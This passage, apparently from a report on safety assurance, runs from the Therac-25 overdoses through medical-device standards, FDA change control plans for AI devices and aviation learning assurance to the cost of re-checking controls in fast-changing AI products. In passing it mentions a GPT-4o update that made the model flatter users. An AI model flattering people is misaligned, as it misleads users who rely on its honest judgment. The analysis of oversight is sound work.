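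Technicians made these changes to the machine in Yakima, Washington, in September. That December, a patient there developed striped burns on her hip. Leveson and Turner report that, according to the hospital's physicist, the staff did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned after such an improvement in safety. AECL told the staff in February 1986 that an overdose was impossible and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The first overdose in Tyler happened less than a month later.

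Others had asked for controls that would work whatever the cause. In September 1985, an independent consultant recommended a separate device to measure the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator requested one in November. AECL didn't install it. The regulator also wanted certain malfunctions to end the treatment, so that the operator couldn't resume it by pressing "P". AECL instead reduced the number of permitted restarts from five to three. In the first Tyler accident, the operator pressed "P" once and the patient felt a second shock.

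### One pass in 256

In January 1987 a different bug caused the Yakima machine to overdose another patient. Before treatment, the operator put the turntable in a position that used a mirror and an ordinary light to show where the beam would strike. The beam was never supposed to fire with the turntable in that position.

A setup routine ran several hundred times while the machine waited for the operator. On each pass it added one to a counter. A second routine looked at the counter, and if the number wasn't zero, it checked the turntable. If the number was zero, the second routine treated the turntable as safe and skipped the check. But the counter was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. After $n$ passes from zero, its value was

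$$c = n \bmod 256$$

which is the remainder when $n$ is divided by 256.

| Pass | Counter | Position check | If the turntable is still at the mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 255 | Runs | The software blocks the beam |
| 256 | 0 | Skipped | The beam can fire |
| 257 | 1 | Runs | The software blocks the beam |

Leveson and Turner explain that the overdose happened because the operator pressed the "set" button just as the counter returned to zero. The check didn't run, so it reported no fault, and the software treated the lack of a reported fault as permission to fire. The smart-home skill that unlocked a front door had a similar defect. Its code treated a missing answer as a yes.

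It would have been hard to find this bug by repeating ordinary tests. If each press of the button falls on a random pass, a single test has a 1 in 256 chance of exposing it. The 59 planted cases that are enough to find a control that fails 5% of the time would miss it with a probability of

$$(255/256)^{59} \approx 0.79$$

A tester working at random would have needed 766 attempts for a 95% chance of finding the counter overflow bug. A tester who knew that the counter was one byte long could have found it in three, by testing passes 255, 256 and 257, much as avionics engineers test around a numerical limit.

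AECL repaired the fault by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value on every pass. The FDA was no longer willing to rely on such repairs. One of its directors wrote that, given the machine's history, he was not convinced the software was free of other faults that could cause serious injury. In February 1987 the agency declared the machine defective and asked AECL to advise hospitals to stop using it for routine treatment.

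AECL's final plan that July included the turntable sensor, which the consultant had recommended almost two years earlier, and a hardware circuit to stop the beam after a single unsafe pulse. An FDA official later wrote that the agency couldn't be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe.

Leveson and Turner had little direct information about how AECL managed its software and had to infer much from letters and testimony. No one could establish which faults caused the Hamilton accident, the first Yakima accident or the earliest accident, in Georgia. An FDA official thought the Hamilton overdose probably had the same cause as the second Yakima overdose.

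### Implemented is not the same as effective

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The current edition, the third, dates from December 2019, according to BSI, the British standards body. Manufacturers have to identify hazards, assess the risks, control them where necessary and monitor whether the controls work.

BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains that manufacturers have to verify each control twice. They first verify that it is in the product, usually while checking that the design matches its specification. They also verify that it is effective, which they can do while checking that the device meets its users' needs.

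AECL's switch repair shows why developers need evidence both that a control is in place and that it prevents the hazard. Technicians installed the repair in Yakima, and the FDA audited AECL's modifications, so there was reasonable evidence that it was in place. It still didn't prevent two overdoses there, because it addressed a fault that probably hadn't caused the Hamilton accident. AECL had calculated how much the new switches improved the machine but had no evidence that patients were safer.

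The same is true of warnings, which the standard also treats as a way to control risk. After the Hamilton accident, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to check the turntable by eye before each treatment. Copies of the letter could prove that AECL had issued the warning, but someone would have had to watch operators at work to find out whether they followed it.

### Safety classes

IEC 62304 sets out how manufacturers should develop and maintain the software in medical devices. The first edition, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, remains in force. In July 2026, Johner Institute, a German consultancy, reported that the committee had received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft of a second edition, and that the new edition might not be published until 2029.

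The standard has three safety classes, which depend on the worst harm the software could contribute to after the manufacturer has taken account of controls outside the software. The class determines how much evidence the manufacturer has to produce, as Jama Software's *What Is IEC 62304?* explains. The examples here are invented:

| Class | Worst outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | No hazardous situation, or an acceptable risk | A program that prints a record of past treatments |
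| B | Non-serious injury | A skin-warming device that could cause mild burns |
| C | Death or serious injury | A program that sets the dose of a powerful drug |

When choosing a class, manufacturers have to assume that the software will fail, so AECL could not have used its figure of $10^{-11}$ to argue for a lower one. The class also depends on safeguards outside the software, which AECL left out when it reused its code. On the Therac-20, hardware circuits stopped the beam and made the editing bug harmless, so the software might have qualified for Class A if judged on this hazard alone. The same code on the Therac-25, without those circuits, would have belonged in Class C.

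NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a plan to replace the three classes with two levels. The higher level would combine classes B and C. According to Johner Institute, some members of the German committee are discussing how manufacturers could partly restore the distinction between them in their own development plans.

### A trace for an infusion pump

BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* points out that software can only contribute to a chain of events that ends in harm; it isn't a hazard in itself. Much of the work is finding those chains and where to interrupt them. Under IEC 62304, the manufacturer must record the links from each hazardous situation to the part of the software involved, the specific cause, the control and the evidence that the control works.

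A hypothetical pump delivers a strong painkiller into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse types in, in millilitres per hour. Too much of the drug can stop the patient's breathing, so the pump's software is in Class C unless something outside the software limits the flow.

| Link | Entry in the manufacturer's record |
|---|---|
| Hazardous situation | The patient receives ten times the prescribed rate |
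| Part of the software | The keypad module |
| Cause | The module misses a decimal point that the nurse types quickly, so 5.0 becomes 50 |
| Control | A separate module refuses to start the pump above 10 ml per hour |
| Evidence that the control is implemented | The pump starts at 9.9 and 10.0 and refuses to start at 10.1 |
| Evidence that the control is effective | Engineers deliberately introduce the keypad fault, enter the full range of prescriptions and check that no tenfold overdose gets through |

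This control would pass the implementation test but fail the effectiveness test. If a child's prescription is 0.5 ml per hour, the fault turns it into 5, which is below the limit, and the pump starts. Let $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest rates that doctors prescribe, and $L$ the limit. To allow every correct prescription and stop every tenfold error, the limit has to satisfy

$$r_{\max} \le L < 10\,r_{\min}$$

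No single limit can do this if the highest prescription is ten or more times the lowest. If adults receive 2 to 10 ml per hour and children 0.2 to 1, the manufacturer needs at least two limits, such as 10 for adults and 1 for children. The software would then need a reliable way to determine whether the patient is an adult or a child, and an error there is another possible cause of harm to add to the record.

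Now suppose an update lets hospitals use a solution five times as concentrated. Adult prescriptions fall to between 0.4 and 2 ml per hour, so a tenfold error at the lower end produces a rate of 4 ml per hour, well below the limit of 10. The limit and the module that enforces it are unchanged, and the old implementation tests still pass, but the control no longer protects many of the patients it was designed for.

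IEC 62304, *Medical device software* (2006), has a separate section on the risks of software changes. The manufacturer has to analyse whether a change creates new causes of harm or interferes with existing controls. In this case, an engineer who followed the links from the painkiller's settings to the control would find the limit of 10. If somebody had recorded why 10 was chosen, the engineer would also see that it depended on the old concentration. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that later changes don't accidentally undo them.

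### What recall data show about changes

The best-known evidence that changing software is dangerous comes from the FDA's 2002 guidance, *General Principles of Software Validation*. Of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, the FDA attributed 242 (7.7%) to software. In 192 of those 242 (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the defect while changing the software after its first release.

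The 79% figure shows that a manufacturer who tested only the first version thoroughly would have missed the cause of most of these recalls. It doesn't show that an update is riskier than a first release, because a manufacturer launches a product once and may then update it many times, and the FDA didn't say how many updates had caused no trouble. US rules have required manufacturers to validate changes to device software since 1997. In February 2026 the FDA replaced most of its quality rules with the international standard ISO 13485, whose requirements it considers substantially similar, according to the FDA's *Computer Software Assurance*.

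Newer studies are less consistent. Alemzadeh (2013) counted recalls from 2006 to 2011 and classed 1,210 of 5,294 as computer-related. The review *Evidence-based clinical engineering* attributes 64% of those to software, which is about 15% of all the recalls. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues used the causes recorded in the FDA's database for devices that reached the market because they resembled existing ones. The trade magazine 24x7 reported figures for the first quarter of 2026.

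| Source | Recalls | Share due to software |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, 1992–1998 | 3,140 | 8% |
| Alemzadeh, 2006–2011 | 5,294 | about 15% |
| Chen and colleagues, devices not on the FDA's AI list | 43,100 | 9% |
| Chen and colleagues, AI devices | 162 | 46% |
| 24x7, early 2026 | 219 | 11% |

These percentages don't form a trend, because the studies cover different devices and define a software recall differently. Even for AI devices, the estimates vary widely. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, published in 2025, attributed 85 of 113 recalls (75%) to software. High shares are to be expected for AI devices, since many are mostly software.

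None of these studies gives a newer figure to replace the 79%. In the larger group that Chen and colleagues examined, the FDA labelled the cause of 283 of the 3,715 software recalls, or about 8%, as a change to the software's design or poor control of changes. This lower figure doesn't show that updates have become safer, because the FDA's labels describe the kind of fault, not when it arose. Most of the other recalls are labelled "software design", which could easily include faults from an update.

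*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (2023) found that each additional approved modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of the most serious kind of recall. These figures cover all modifications, including those to hardware and materials. They can't show that the modifications caused the recalls, because complicated or troublesome devices probably need more changes and are recalled more often anyway.

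### Incomplete links and separate documents for auditors

Manufacturers often don't keep the records these standards require. *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mader, Jones and colleagues, 2013) evaluated the links in ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the FDA, and described such information as "often weak". *Traceability gap analysis for assessing the conformance of software traceability* (Rempel, Mäder and colleagues, 2015) used a program to compare the records of seven safety-critical projects with the relevant guidelines, and found that none fully complied. A missing link is not necessarily dangerous, and both samples are small and more than ten years old.

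One reason is that the people who analyse hazards often work separately from the people who write the code. *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023) says that this separation makes safety cases hard to maintain as a system changes. The likely result, described in an article in 24x7, is that manufacturers have released changes to devices without updating their design records, leaving the risk assessments out of date.

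According to the Johner Institute, even large corporations sometimes write two versions of their software requirements, one for auditors and one for developers. It blames this partly on a confusing chapter in IEC 62304, which leads companies to write requirements that satisfy the standard but that programmers can't use. The institute advises manufacturers on these standards, so it sees many such documents but also has a commercial interest in the problem. If the links are in the auditors' version, a complete set of them is very weak evidence about the device.

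Even a complete and honestly kept trace might not have prevented the second Yakima overdose. Suppose AECL had listed the wrong turntable position as a hazard, linked it to the position check and tested that check a hundred times. The record would have had no gaps, and the chance that every test passed would have been about two in three. The fault was in the control itself. For a hazard this serious, a second control that doesn't depend on the software is worth more than better records of the first, and the FDA eventually insisted on one.

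Leveson and Turner object more generally that standards may lead companies to do less for safety once they feel that following the rules has met their legal and moral duties. That is plausible, but AECL's case supports it only weakly, because AECL produced too few records rather than too many. At a user meeting in March 1987, its representative said that the company had tested its latest changes but not documented the tests.

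When AECL did submit test results, an FDA reviewer noticed that the data meant to show that the editing bug was fixed "prove the exact opposite result". AECL's quality assurance manager investigated and reported that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly and that the machine worked. The reviewer could spot the discrepancy only because AECL had to write the results down.

Leveson and Turner also recommend giving users more information, and cite a US Air Force rule for space systems as a model. The rule requires contractors to give operators a report on the system's hazards, tests and operating limits, and on earlier failures of similar systems. Contractors must also update the accident history for as long as the system is in use. The hospitals that used the Therac-25 received no such report, and learned about one another's accidents mostly by talking among themselves.

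## Changes approved in advance for AI medical devices

Because a software change can make a medical device dangerous, the FDA normally reviews significant changes before manufacturers release them. This review is awkward for AI devices, which manufacturers improve by retraining on new data. The FDA authorised 1,430 AI devices between 1995 and the end of 2025, 76% of them in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

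Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is equivalent to one already on sale. These reviews took a median of 151 days in 2024, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025). A company that retrained its model every three months would submit the second version before the FDA had decided on the first.

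Healthcare Dive describes AI devices as "locked" when the FDA began work on the problem, meaning that the algorithm could not change after release. A locked model is easy to document, but it can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients. In 2019 the FDA proposed approving some changes in advance. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make and explains how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission.

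### The law and the three parts of a plan

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022 with section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't win approval for a weak product by promising to improve it later. To show that a new device is equivalent to an older one, a company must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the manufacturer has since changed under a plan.

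The details are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency finalised that December. The FDA's August 2025 version, the latest, keeps the same three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also covers how often updates will happen, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
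- The *modification protocol* sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The company fixes the acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers.
- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what happens if the company makes all of them.

The FDA suggests a table that links each planned change to its retraining and testing methods, which extends traceability to software that doesn't exist yet. The plan adds to the manufacturer's usual risk management and software records under standards such as ISO 14971 and IEC 62304.

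The guidance is only advice, but a company has to follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under federal law, and the FDA could have the device seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

### An X-ray model and new machines

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer has validated the software only for certain X-ray machines. It plans to retrain the model to raise its *sensitivity*, the share of misplaced tubes it detects, and to extend the software to more machines. The FDA leaves the percentages blank, so those in the table are invented.

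| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Allowed range | Retraining on new chest X-rays and adding X-ray machines, for the same patients and purpose |
| Acceptance thresholds | Sensitivity rises from 85% to 90%, and results on the new machines are statistically equivalent to those on the old ones |
| Failure rule | If the model misses a threshold, the company records the failure and doesn't release the change |
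| Label update | The company adds the new machines and performance figures, and tells users what changed |

The failure rule has an exception. If the company investigates and finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan, it may run the test again.

The label has to describe the version that users have. The FDA warns that a label could mislead people if it mentions changes the company hasn't yet made, whereas OpenAI deliberately writes its Model Spec ahead of its models. Devices that carry a unique identifier also need a new one for each new version, so a hospital should be able to tell the versions apart, which customers couldn't do from an alias such as "deepseek-chat".

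The FDA's other examples show how narrow a plan is:

| Device | The plan covers | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding-tube software | More X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs on the same images |
| Skin-lesion software | More phones with good enough cameras | A heat-sensing camera, or a version that patients use themselves |
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms | Predicting that a patient will become unstable |
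| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with one condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

In the FDA's example, the collapsed-lung function is as accurate as the feeding-tube one, but it still needs a new submission because the FDA never reviewed the software for that purpose. The ventilator company makes the change it planned but uses a different method to decide which answers are correct, so the thresholds no longer mean what the FDA thought they meant.

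### Fibresolve, a real update

Fibresolve analyses CT scans of the chest to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan, and its maker, IMVARIA, used the plan to develop version 2. The update adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

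Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA. Version 2 had to show a sensitivity above 30% and a *specificity*, the share of patients without IPF whom it correctly clears, above 80%. It also had to show that it was not much worse than version 1. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two versions' scores, the requirement was

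$$\text{lower confidence limit of } (s_2 - s_1) > -10 \text{ percentage points}$$

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily. The 30% threshold was probably stricter in practice than the 10-point margin, which looks generous because it could let sensitivity fall from 41% to about 31%. If IMVARIA applied the threshold to all 300 patients at the usual 5% significance level, a version had to detect at least 33 of the 83 people with IPF, only one fewer than the 34 that Version 1 had detected.

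The evidence that version 2 is *better* is much weaker. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 and raised 26 false alarms instead of 29. The two versions disagreed about only 10 patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time.

IMVARIA had used the same 300 patients to validate version 1. It trained version 2 on other people, but a company that tests successive versions on the same group can gradually learn what passes. Both versions detected only 11.8% of IPF cases among patients whose lung capacity was well preserved. An update can satisfy a plan like this one by being no worse than a version that already had a serious weakness.

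### Uptake and public information

Few manufacturers use these plans. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 (17%) of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Nearly all of that year came before the final guidance, so a low figure is unsurprising. But RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that a *JAMA Health Forum* study covering 2023 to 2025 also found that most manufacturers of AI devices don't use them. The researchers considered this a "missed opportunity".

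The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. Companies may leave out trade secrets. Many of the 2024 summaries lacked even more basic information:

| Information in the public summary | Devices, out of 168 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91 (54%) |
| Sex of the patients in the test data | 73 (43%) |
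| Both sensitivity and specificity | 49 (29%) |
| Race or ethnicity of the patients | 26 (15%) |

The figure for sensitivity and specificity makes the summaries look somewhat worse than they are, because these measures don't suit software that sharpens an image or measures an organ without giving a yes-or-no answer. The figures on patients are harder to excuse. If a hospital doesn't know whom the company tested the first version on, it can't judge whether "no worse than before" is good enough for its own patients.

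### Performance after release

There is little evidence from real use. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse the public summaries of 1,227 AI devices. The share that described testing at several sites rose from 20% to more than 50%, but the share with *prospective* tests, which follow new patients instead of reusing old records, stayed at about 10%. A separate review found registered trials for only 0.3% of the radiology tools it covered, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

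The same language model also classified 1,841 reports of incidents with AI devices by type of event. Its label differed from the manufacturer's in 119 of them. Human reviewers compared the two labels on a sample, and when they had a preference, they chose the model's 88% of the time. In one case, a stroke patient vomited and stopped breathing inside an MRI scanner, and died. The manufacturer classed this as an injury, but all four reviewers thought it should count as a death.

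That is only about 1.5 reports per device. The rate may be low because the devices are safe or because errors go unnoticed, since a radiologist who misses a tumour that the software also missed may never find out. Many of the reports concern hardware, such as faulty ultrasound probes. The reports can't show whether updates made under a plan are safer or more dangerous than other updates. In late 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and what should trigger a response, as Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review* notes.

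### Faster updates or weaker scrutiny

Supporters of the plans mostly argue that they speed up updates. A surgeons' society warns in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* that without the plans, reviews could become a bottleneck that keeps beneficial updates from patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that such improvements could previously take years to reach a product.

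In some ways, a better argument is that the company has to commit to its thresholds before it sees the results. OpenAI explained what its framework required of GPT-5.3-Codex only after the model had passed the thresholds for a High rating. A device maker that wanted to reinterpret its plan at that point would generally have to file a new submission, because the FDA treats a change to the plan as a significant change to the device.

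The objection to approving changes in advance is that nobody outside the company looks at the results before patients are affected. The company runs the tests, decides whether it has passed and judges whether a failure had an unrelated cause. When it later submits a new version, the FDA expects a summary of the changes made under the plan but doesn't intend to re-examine whether they were adequate. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, notes that the FDA's original proposal drew serious criticism and could let devices that keep changing into clinics without continuing regulatory review.

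A company could also pass by persistence. If an inferior model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tries ten such models with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The FDA asks companies how they will prevent repeated use of the test data from biasing the results. Asking this helps only if the company records every use of the data and an inspector might read the record.

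For a narrow diagnostic tool, the plans still seem a reasonable compromise. The FDA has reviewed the tests, though not the results, and without a plan the model might not be retrained for years. But the compromise depends on the FDA's ability to check, and the agency has been losing experienced people. By December 2025, nearly 90% of those who had led its key offices and programmes in 2024 had left, according to DLA Piper's *2025 FDA in focus and 2026 outlook*. That figure doesn't measure how many inspectors remain, but it gives little reason to expect closer supervision.

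### What a general-purpose model lacks

These plans work best for a device with a narrow purpose, because the company can list the changes it will make and the harms they might cause. This is harder for a chatbot, whose users may ask it for legal advice, computer code or comfort. AI providers also routinely replace whole models, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan is not permission for "autonomous learning, new intended uses, or unrestricted model replacement".

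Performance must also be measurable. For Fibresolve, surgical tissue helped establish the right diagnosis in 284 of the 300 patients. No comparable test can show whether a chatbot's reply was too flattering, so developers often use another AI model as the judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance sets no thresholds for how well such a judge must perform. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asked how to evaluate a machine that supervises another.

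A change control plan would have helped OpenAI only partly with its GPT-4o update of April 2025. An impact assessment would have made the company consider the combined effect of changes that it had tested separately. But the update could still have met every threshold, because none of them would have concerned flattery unless somebody had thought to include it. (A single part of a chatbot, such as a filter for questions about biological weapons, is much closer to a medical device in this respect.)

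*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) notes that regulators designed approval for fixed products, but some medical agents will keep changing after release. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates. It suggests that companies set firm limits on these updates and recommends that they discuss each case with the agency first.

General-purpose models also lack a regulator with comparable powers. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires a developer to get permission for each update. The disclosure triggers that Abraham and Bucknall propose would make companies report or retest after a change, but wouldn't require anyone to agree to the thresholds beforehand, so a developer that missed its own threshold could lower it.

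## Which avionics and medical methods suit fast-changing AI, and which cost too much

AI developers can copy methods from avionics and medical devices without a regulator ordering them to. For each method, they need to know whether it works on a neural network and how many hours it takes when the system changes every week. Some methods work well on most of an AI product, but engineers learn very little from them about the network inside it.

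### What engineers can trace

When avionics software switches off a radar, an engineer can point to the line of code responsible. A neural network has no such line. A typical layer turns a list of numbers $x$ into another list $y$:

$$y = f(Wx + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ contain numbers learned in training, and $f$ is a simple fixed function. The calculation uses every number in $W$ for every input. The same weights help a chatbot write a poem and refuse to explain how to make a poison, so nobody can point to the ones that implement a rule against flattery.

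This also makes structural coverage nearly useless for the network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give 100% coverage of a network, because every input exercises all of its neurons to some degree. Some large language models use only part of their weights for each word, so they would need more tests, but full coverage would still be little evidence that their answers are right.

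Carmakers have the same problem. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) says that ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles, requires traceability from the safety of the whole vehicle down to the AI component but gives no specific method for achieving it. To comply, a company would have to invent part of the method itself.

Much of what went wrong in the AI cases, however, was in ordinary software around the network. At Anthropic and OpenAI, an error in how training environments passed on text exposed models' reasoning to graders. The confirmation command missing from the Coda skill belonged in a bundled program. Engineers can trace prompts, filters, routing and training code much as they trace avionics software. Prompts are a partial exception because engineers can record who wrote each instruction and why, but have to test whether the model follows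 it.

| Method | Code around the model | The network itself |
|---|---|---|
| Links from requirements | Lead to particular lines of code | Lead to training data, training runs and tests, but not to individual weights |
| Structural coverage | Finds code that no test runs | Says very little |
| Tests written from requirements | Usually give a clear pass or fail | Give a failure rate, so engineers need many cases |
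| Change impact analysis | Can narrow down what to re-check | Narrows down little, because retraining can alter any behaviour |
| Checking that a control is in place and effective | Works | Works if testers can define the harm |

### Aviation's answer for machine learning

EASA, the European aviation regulator, asks for *learning assurance* where requirements can't be traced to code in the usual way. Developers have to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They also have to show that the trained model meets its requirements and works on inputs that weren't in its training data. EASA's March 2024 concept paper sets out the steps.

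Suppose a company is building a camera system that helps pilots find the runway. It first defines the conditions in which the system must work, such as daylight, paved runways and at least 5 km of visibility. From these it derives requirements for the data, including where the images come from, who labels them and how well they represent each kind of weather. It divides the images into three independent sets, one to train the model, one to compare versions during development and one for the final test.

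After training, the company tests the model and freezes it. It then converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer, checks that the conversion hasn't made the model worse, and tests the whole system against the original requirements. EASA draws these steps as a W because they add a second V to the V-shaped diagram engineers traditionally use for design and testing. The ordinary software around the model stays under the existing rules.

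The links run from requirements to data, training and tests. If the system misses snow-covered runways, an engineer can check whether any of the images that went into that version showed snow. If developers discover a new requirement during development, such as a minimum image brightness, they have to pass it on to the people assessing the aircraft's safety, as with derived requirements in ordinary avionics software.

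EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the model might do on new inputs. One simple version uses the final test set. If the model gets a share $\hat{e}$ of $n$ independent test images wrong, then with confidence $1-\delta$ its true error rate $e$ satisfies

$$e \le \hat{e} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If a model gets 1% of 10,000 test images wrong, the upper limit on its true error rate is about 2.2% at 95% confidence. Halving that 1.2-point margin takes four times as many images. The formula also holds only if pilots meet the same mix of conditions as in the test and nobody used the test images to choose the model. EASA's demands for independent data and monitoring after release address those two conditions.

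An error rate of 2% per image is far from one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. EASA says it will initially accept no learned components at the two most critical software levels, because experience is limited and some methods for proving compliance don't exist yet.

The FAA has started with individual products. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed more computing power. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy its rules. This was an easy case because the function was at Level D, the lowest level with any objectives, and the pilot makes the decision. Engineers could also presumably compare the network's answers with those of the older algorithm, whereas no reference algorithm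 exists for good conversation.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose employers include Collins, also report that the FAA thinks a planned international standard for machine learning in aircraft emphasises the development process too much and the finished model too little. The agency wants evidence about the model itself, such as its expected error and how much its output shifts when the input changes slightly. This seems right for AI companies as well, since a perfect record of how OpenAI trained GPT-4o wouldn't have shown that the model flattered people.

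That record would still have been useful because it would have shown the thumbs-up signal as a new influence on training, which might have prompted somebody to ask what users reward. The list of operating conditions is the hard part to transfer. A runway camera has such a list, and a filter for biology questions could have one, but a general chatbot's users can ask about anything.

The method is unfinished even in aviation. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on linking the system's operating conditions to those of the AI component and then to the network. EASA itself told a conference of aviation authorities in September that engineers may not be able to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones (EASA, 2026).

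### How slowly the rules move, and how quickly AI does

EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and its first proposed rules on November 10, 2025. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, and EASA says it should maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported on September 10 that public comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet responded to them or issued the second proposal, which will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

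The technical guidance has moved a little faster. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human presence, and took comments until August 12. The committee behind the planned international standard listed the problems in April 2021, and was aiming for a first release in mid-2026 that would cover only the less critical levels, C and D.

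Medical reviews are quicker, but still too slow for most AI products. The FDA's median review takes 151 days, and in that time DeepSeek would typically have upgraded the model behind "deepseek-chat" twice. Anthropic announced two changes to Fable 5's safeguards and then a new version within 84 days of launch. Companies may well make many smaller changes without announcing them.

The evidence on cost is weaker than the evidence on delay. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if American and European regulators don't agree on a common process, duplicated certification would raise costs "dramatically" and probably keep machine learning out of aircraft. They give no figures, and they work for companies that would pay those costs. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, calls a certification process lasting several years "untenable" for a company that releases models weekly or daily. The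 timetable is clearly too long, but Zhao doesn't measure the cost of the individual methods, and some of them take little work. Redwood Research estimated a couple of person-weeks for catching most faulty training environments.

### Forty controls and five changes a day

A simple example shows where the work comes from. Suppose a company has 40 safety controls, each takes two hours to re-check, and engineers change the system five times a day. If they re-check every control after every change, they need

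$$5 \times 40 \times 2 = 400 \text{ hours a day}$$

or 50 people working eight hours each. If each change affects only three controls and engineers re-check only those, they need

$$5 \times 3 \times 2 = 30 \text{ hours a day}$$

or about four people. Both companies use the same tests. The second can do with far fewer people because it has kept links from each part of the system to the controls that depend on it, so that change impact analysis can find the right three.

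If the links are incomplete, the engineers will miss some affected controls. Suppose they miss one in 50. With 15 affected controls a day, that is about three every ten working days. A full re-check every ten working days takes 80 hours, which adds eight hours a day on average and brings the total to 38. No missed control then goes unexamined for longer than two weeks. This combination seems a much better use of time than either simpler policy.

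Three controls is a reasonable figure for a change to a filter or a router. It is too low for a retrained model or a new system prompt, which could affect any of the 40 controls, so each of those changes needs the full 80 hours. Retraining the model once a month adds about four hours of work a day, but if engineers rewrite the prompt every afternoon, the company would need close to ten more people.

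Software can do part of the checking. If it handles 30 of the 40 controls, the staff's share of a full re-check falls from 80 hours to 20. Several recent proposals would put safety claims in a form that software can read, to make this possible.

### Safety claims that software can check

A conventional safety case is a document that people write and revise by hand. Zhao proposes one that the company's release software updates automatically. Each safety claim becomes a record with six parts:

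$$\text{claim} = (P, D, M, v, E, C)$$

$P$ is the property's name, $D$ is its description in words, $M$ is the measure, $v$ is the result, $E$ is the evidence and $C$ is the context. In Zhao's example, an image classifier scores 0.85 for accuracy under a standard attack. The evidence includes a hash of the model's file, and the context includes the dataset and the software version. If engineers replace the model, its hash no longer matches the recorded one, so the software can block the release until somebody repeats the test.

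This would let a company's own staff, though not outsiders, link an evaluation to the model in use. Abraham and Bucknall couldn't find such a link at any provider.

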